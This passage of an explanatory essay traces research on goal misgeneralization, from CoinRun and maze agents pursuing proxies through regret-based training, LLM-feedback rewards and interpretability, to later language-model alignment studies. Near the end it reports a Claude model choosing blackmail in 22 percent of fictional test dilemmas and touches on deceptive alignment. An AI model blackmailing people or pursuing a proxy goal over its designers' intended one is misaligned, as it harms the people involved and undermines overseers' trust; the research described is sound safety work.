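The idea behind the experiment came from the theorists. MIRI, the institute Belrose singled out, supported the paper by Hubinger and colleagues. The analogy with evolution, which she regards as debunked, played a smaller part. Barnett proposed Keys and Chests in answer to Hubinger's call for experiments, and mentioned the similarity to human evolution only as a bonus. Keys are scarce in training and abundant in the test, just as calories were scarce for our ancestors and are plentiful now, yet people still crave them.

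The theorists also guessed what the failure would look like. Hubinger expected failures to be easiest to demonstrate when pursuing the proxy helps bring about the reward, as when a robot's sweeping makes a room clean. Shah thought the most likely case was an agent that has to do X to do Y, comes to value both, and then does only X once X becomes easy. After posting the comment, Shah read Barnett's proposal and found that it described almost exactly this situation. The 2021 agent, which gathered keys and opened chests only some of the time, came close to the prediction.

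One reply to Belrose argued that the early researchers made mistakes but their conceptual framework informed the later empirical work, and that progress was slow largely because very few people were involved. Both points match the record here. Another commenter valued one year of recent research over ten years from before 2018, because good models had allowed empirical progress that was previously out of reach. That may be true for language models, but the goal misgeneralization experiment was feasible at least two years before anyone ran it.

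The picture of AI systems as powerful maximizers did have some effect. Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-2019 Review* begins with the traditional argument that agentic systems will apply a great deal of optimization and so produce extreme outcomes that normal engineering can't handle. A researcher worried about this will want to study an optimizer, and a game character that runs to the right until it hits a wall does not look like one. Hubinger's insistence on internal search came from this concern, and it is the best evidence that the picture influenced which experiments researchers ran. But Shah didn't run the experiment either, though he did not insist on internal search.

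If anyone missed an easy chance to run the experiment, it was someone at OpenAI. Hubinger produced his list of experiments as part of research there, with guidance from Christiano, nine months after the company's researchers had published CoinRun. The agents from the CoinRun paper were at most a year old, but the list does not name a particular game for testing what an agent is pursuing.

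## What the demonstrations led to and what the delay cost

Work on the coin result after 2021 is the best available test of the fifth premise, that the delay did some harm. Researchers mostly looked for ways to prevent the failure, and one team examined the internal workings of a network that showed it.

The simplest remedy, moving the coin in a few training levels, works only if the designers already suspect that the coin's position matters. Later methods are meant to work without that suspicion or to get it from a source other than the designers.

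### Learning two possible rewards

Armstrong and colleagues retrained their CoinRun agent with a proprietary algorithm called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). After ordinary training, the agent explored 50 levels with moved coins, mainly by running right. The researchers gave it no reward and saved the images from the first 50 timesteps. ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate reward functions. In effect, one rewarded reaching the end of the level and the other rewarded getting the coin.

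The researchers then used the two candidate rewards in two ways. A "prudent" agent maximized their average and got the coin on 65.42 percent of new levels, compared with 59.13 percent for the standard agent. In the other version, a person compared two images, each showing a high-scoring moment under one candidate, and picked the right one. The agent then trained for 100,000 more timesteps on the chosen reward and reached 71.70 percent.

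Armstrong and colleagues call this a more than four-fold improvement, because the retrained agent beat their random baseline by 16.20 points and the standard agent beat it by 3.63. The improvement is more modest when measured by missed coins, which fell from about 41 percent to 28. They also say the method used no new reward information in the changed levels. That is true of the prudent agent, but a person who picks one of two images is telling the algorithm what the reward is. Because ACE is proprietary, other researchers cannot easily check whether it would find a useful pair of candidates in a game where nobody knew the answer beforehand.

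### Asking a language model

Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, to identify possible proxy goals. They used the Procgen maze with the cheese confined to a top-right region, whose size they varied from 1 to 10. They paused training after 50 million timesteps, gave GPT-4 a sample of the agent's recorded runs and a description of the set-up, and asked how this training might fail to teach the right goal. In 80 percent of the queries, GPT-4 pointed out that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable.

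Nait El Barj and Sautory assumed that designers might be unable to take the obvious next step of training on mazes with the cheese in other places, for instance because they had no reward function for those mazes. Instead, the researchers ran the paused agent in mazes with the cheese anywhere, recorded 158 runs, formed 1,800 pairs from them, and had GPT-4 judge which run in each pair was better. GPT-4 tended to favour whichever run came second, so they asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the answers.

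From these judgements they trained a reward model. If *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the total rewards it gives to two runs, the predicted probability that GPT-4 prefers the first is

$$P(1 \succ 2)=\frac{e^{S_1}}{e^{S_1}+e^{S_2}}.$$

A run that scores one point more than its rival should therefore win about 73 percent of the time. When the trained model predicted a clear preference, its predictions matched GPT-4's at least 95 percent of the time, but it identified only about half of GPT-4's clear preferences. The agent then trained for its last 25 million timesteps in the original mazes, with this model supplying the reward.

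The agents trained this way did better than ordinarily trained agents on fully random mazes at seven of the ten region sizes, and matched them at the other three. The gain was largest at size 4. There was no gain at size 1, the case closest to the 2021 demonstration, where the cheese is always in the corner. This is probably because the last stage of training took place in those same mazes. The reward model had learned to penalize going to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere, but in the size 1 mazes it never was, so the penalty never applied.

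### Minimizing regret

Both of these methods repair an agent that has already learned the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues asked whether a different training objective could stop it from learning the proxy in the first place. Ordinary training maximizes the average reward over a fixed mix of levels. They propose minimizing the worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the reward a policy earns on a level and the most that any policy could earn there:

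$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta).$$

Here π is the policy, θ is the level and *V* is the expected reward.

The choice matters, for example, in a hypothetical maze task where the cheese is in the corner in 99 percent of the training mazes and elsewhere in the rest, and reaching it earns a reward of 1.

| Policy | Average reward in training | Largest regret on any maze |
|---|---|---|
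| Always goes to the corner | 0.99 | 1 |
| Goes for the cheese, but fails 2 percent of the time in every maze | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Always reaches the cheese | 1 | 0 |

The mouse that ignores the cheese earns a higher average reward than a slightly clumsy mouse that seeks it, so training that stops just short of the optimum can settle on the policy of going to the corner.

In regret-based training, an adversary picks the levels on which the current policy's regret is highest. If the policy always goes to the corner, the adversary picks only mazes with the cheese elsewhere, however rare they were in the original mix. The policy then earns nothing and can improve only by going for the cheese.

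The general proof is short. If a policy can see the whole level, some policy is optimal on every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. Suppose that training gets within a margin ε of this. The policy's regret is then at most ε on any mix of levels that the adversary could choose, and the mix it meets after training is one of those:

$$G(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{deploy}})\;\le\;\max_{\Lambda}G(\pi;\Lambda)\;\le\;\varepsilon,$$

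where Λ stands for a mix of levels. A policy that pursued a proxy at serious cost to the true goal would break this limit.

The theorem does not require the designers to know what the proxy is, but the adversary must be able to choose any level that the agent might meet later, and the reward must be correct on all of those levels. The full guarantee also requires a perfect adversary, though it weakens only in proportion to the adversary's mistakes. If the agent sees only part of the level, as in CoinRun, the limit must include the regret that no single policy could avoid.

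Regret also works better than the more familiar objective of maximizing worst-case reward. Some mazes have no route to the cheese. An adversary that minimized reward would keep choosing those mazes, where every policy earns nothing and none can improve. Regret in an impossible maze is zero, so an adversary that maximizes regret gains nothing by choosing one.

### Where the regret methods fell short

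Real adversaries are far from perfect. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two existing methods in their three gridworlds. Robust prioritized level replay stores levels with high estimated regret and alternates between training on them and sampling new ones from the ordinary mix. ACCEL does the same but also makes random edits to the stored levels. Both need an estimate of the best possible score on a level. The practical version uses the agent's highest score there so far, and a second version computes the true best score, which is feasible in a small gridworld.

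Every regret method taught the agent to go for the cheese when only 1 percent of the training mazes had it outside the corner, whereas ordinary training needed about 10 percent. ACCEL with exact scores succeeded on all three tasks at every nonzero share tested of levels where the goal and the proxy differed, down to one level in 100,000. With each weaker combination of method and scores, the agent followed the proxy when that share fell below some threshold.

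The worst result came in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than ordinary training. The important levels have ten keys and only three chests, and an untrained agent rarely opens many chests by luck. Its best score on these levels is therefore low, so the estimated regret is small and the adversary does not select the levels that would have corrected the agent.

Replay has a more basic limit when no training level separates the proxy from the goal, as in the original 2021 experiments, because it cannot store a level that never came up. ACCEL could still prevent the failure, but only if its random edits could create levels that separate the two, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner. Someone has to write an edit that does this, but they only need to realize that the cheese could be somewhere else, which is much easier than suspecting that the agent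 will confuse cheese with corners.

### Inside the maze agent

A follow-up study by Mini and colleagues, which Alexander Turner proposed and supervised, examined the wrong goal by looking inside the agent's network. Their statistics on the size 5 maze agent showed that it went for the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others. The network has 3.5 million parameters. About halfway through, it represents the maze as 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, called channels, or 32,768 numbers in all. The researchers picked out by eye 11 channels that had high values wherever the cheese was.

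To test this interpretation, they replaced the values in those 11 channels with values from another maze and checked whether the agent's most likely move changed at the junction between the two routes. It changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11 percent when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore mostly pass the cheese's location to the rest of the network, though they also carry some other information.

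The researchers then raised one of the 32,768 numbers, in a single channel, to 5.5. Without any retraining, the mouse often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

Their control was only partial. The mouse sometimes ignored the edited spot, just as it sometimes ignored the cheese, and it was harder to steer to places far from its usual path to the top right corner. The researchers measured control by averaging the probabilities that the agent gave to each step on the direct route to a target. In 13 by 13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Putting real cheese on the target worked better than either, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too.

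They also subtracted a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activity in a maze with cheese and in the same maze without it. Over 100 mazes, this made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese, and it often acted as if it could not see any. Adding the vector had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top right corner drew the agent towards that corner, while subtracting it had no effect.

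This analysis gets further than the 2021 work on CoinRun, which could not distinguish a network that fails to detect a moved coin from one that detects it and gives it no value. The maze network detected cheese in places where the agent often ignored it, so a failure to detect the cheese does not explain why the agent went to the corner. But the 11 channels relate to the cheese, the goal that the designers wanted. Mini and colleagues could strengthen the agent's tendency to go to the corner, but did not find the part of the network that produced it. They also did not test whether the network plans a route.

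Another way to inspect a policy is to train one that people can read. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) includes a case study of SYMPOL, a method that produces a decision tree instead of a neural network. The agent learned to cross a gridworld in which the goal and the lava never moved. Anyone reading the tree could see that the agent had learned to solve this one layout and not to seek the goal. When either the goal or the lava was moved, the agent got stuck. This is a capability failure by the 2021 team's definition, but it is still a useful example of finding the problem before running the test.

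The maze work also fed into research on language models. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), which shares several researchers with the maze study, describes the same kind of subtraction, taking the difference in a model's activity between two contrasting prompts and adding a multiple of it while the model is writing. It cites the maze study as earlier evidence that the middle layers are the best place to intervene. But the maze team took the idea of a steering vector from a 2022 study of language models, so language-model steering would probably have developed without the maze work.

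### Whether small agents tell us about large ones

The value of an earlier coin result depends largely on whether results from small agents apply to bigger systems. One argument for its value is that small agents allow experiments that would be too expensive on a large model. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 copies of one maze agent to see how much chance alone could change its preferences, and Brown and Young fitted their model of training history to 298 agents. The designers of a small agent also know exactly what they rewarded, whereas the reward for a language model may come from thousands of human ratings that nobody can summarize in a line. And if a researcher claims that a channel in a maze agent's network tracks the cheese, anyone with the network can test this by changing the channel and watching where the mouse goes.

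The ambiguity a proxy creates doesn't depend on network size either. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model with 8 billion parameters on different sets of synthetic documents. One set explained certain cheese preferences by a liking for affordable things, the other by a liking for American things. Both copies then trained on identical conversations expressing those preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards the first copy preferred cheaper items in art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. As in the mazes of Brown and Young, the earlier training determined what the agent learned from ambiguous examples.

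The same experiment also shows a large difference between language models and CoinRun agents, because Li and colleagues changed the outcome by explaining the reasons in words, and CoinRun agents cannot read. A language model also starts with a great deal of knowledge about what people want, and a designer can tell it the goal. GPT-4 usually noticed the confusion between the cheese and the corner from a description and some recordings, although noticing a flaw in another system's training is easier than avoiding one in its own.

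Small agents also do not know that they are being trained or tested, so they cannot show the deceptive alignment that many researchers worry about most, and they do little planning. The experiments do not show how often such failures occur in practice, because the 2021 team chose or built each environment so that a proxy would match the reward perfectly. The share of moved coins or cheese needed to prevent the failure varied tenfold even among similar gridworlds, so nobody could use those percentages to decide how varied a language model's training should be.

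Some researchers think experiments of this general kind reveal little about advanced AI. In an online discussion of MIRI's attitude to experiments, one participant described how its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky might respond to them. He would learn nothing from a result he had confidently predicted, and he would expect the lesson of an unpredicted one not to carry over to a future general intelligence, because of known differences between it and current systems. Another participant objected that machine learning researchers had disagreed beforehand about whether larger models would cope better or worse with unfamiliar inputs, and had learned something from the answer. A sceptic replied that neither answer bore on the main problem, which was that an AI's capabilities would carry over to new situations better than its alignment. The sceptic added that researchers would meet nothing analogous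 to the full problem until it was almost too late.

The first half of this objection fits the coin experiment well, since Shah and Hubinger had both expected something like it in 2019. But CoinRun also shows, on a small scale, the sceptic's main concern, which is capabilities that outlast alignment. The sceptic was also interested in a project that trained a language model to avoid describing violence, because it might reveal what the model had learned in place of the intended idea. By that standard, the work inside the maze network is more useful than the video of the mouse, because it can partly show what the network learned in place of the intended goal.

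Hubinger, who now works at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, judged most current language models to be fairly well aligned in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (posted as evhub, 2025), but he remained very worried about later ones. One of his reasons was that people can easily verify the misalignment they have met so far. The coin agent is an extreme example, as anyone can see it run past the coin. The experiment gives researchers no practice with the harder case, where overseers cannot tell whether the system has done what they wanted.

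In 2026, researchers are still working out how far good behaviour that a language model learns in one setting extends to others. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, including Hubinger, 2026) began with a Claude model that took a harmful action, such as blackmail, in 22 percent of a set of fictional dilemmas. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in very similar dilemmas cut this only to 15 percent. When the examples also contained good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 percent, but training so close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits. Teaching the model to advise people on their own dilemmas worked as well on the test with one twenty-eighth of the data, and also improved the wider audit. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) was less encouraging. Training on documents about AIs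 behaving well or badly changed a model's answers to questions like those in the documents, but the difference between the two mostly disappeared in realistic conversations and agent tasks. In December, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) still said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Small agents could have warned researchers to expect such failures, but researchers could not have learned from CoinRun that training on advice about other people's dilemmas would work better than practice on the test.

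### What an earlier result could have changed

Any estimate of the delay's effect is a judgement. If someone had moved the coin early in 2019, the result would have come about two years sooner, but much of the later work could not have moved with it, because GPT-4 did not exist and the regret methods date from 2020 to 2022. The inventors of those methods had wanted agents that learned faster and coped better with hard levels. Researchers could plausibly have done the maze analysis by 2021, because it needed only a trained network and a way to edit its activity.

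The pace after 2021 also suggests that the lack of an example was not the main thing holding research back. ACCEL was available in 2022, but nobody published work using it against goal misgeneralization until July 2025. Nait El Barj and Sautory wrote in 2024 that work on inner alignment had gone more slowly than work on reward misspecification. They blamed the difficulty of detecting inner alignment failures and the belief that these failures would matter mainly for more complex tasks in the future. Both obstacles remained more than two years after the coin example appeared.

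An earlier example might have helped more by getting researchers into the habit of changing something that training had kept constant and watching what the system does. If that habit had been common by 2020, the people who began training language models on human ratings over the next two years might have run more tests far from their training data. In 2025, safety training for Claude 4 was still mostly ordinary conversation, although the model was already acting through software tools, and Kutasov and colleagues think this gap largely explains the blackmail. Researchers used to such tests might have checked for the problem sooner. But the company found it through its own audit, and a result from a cartoon game six years earlier seems unlikely to have changed its training schedule.

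The fifth premise is therefore probably true, but the delay did little harm. It most likely set back the study of small agents by a year or two, and may have kept a few people from taking up the subject when very few were working on it. There is little sign that the delay made today's language models less safe.
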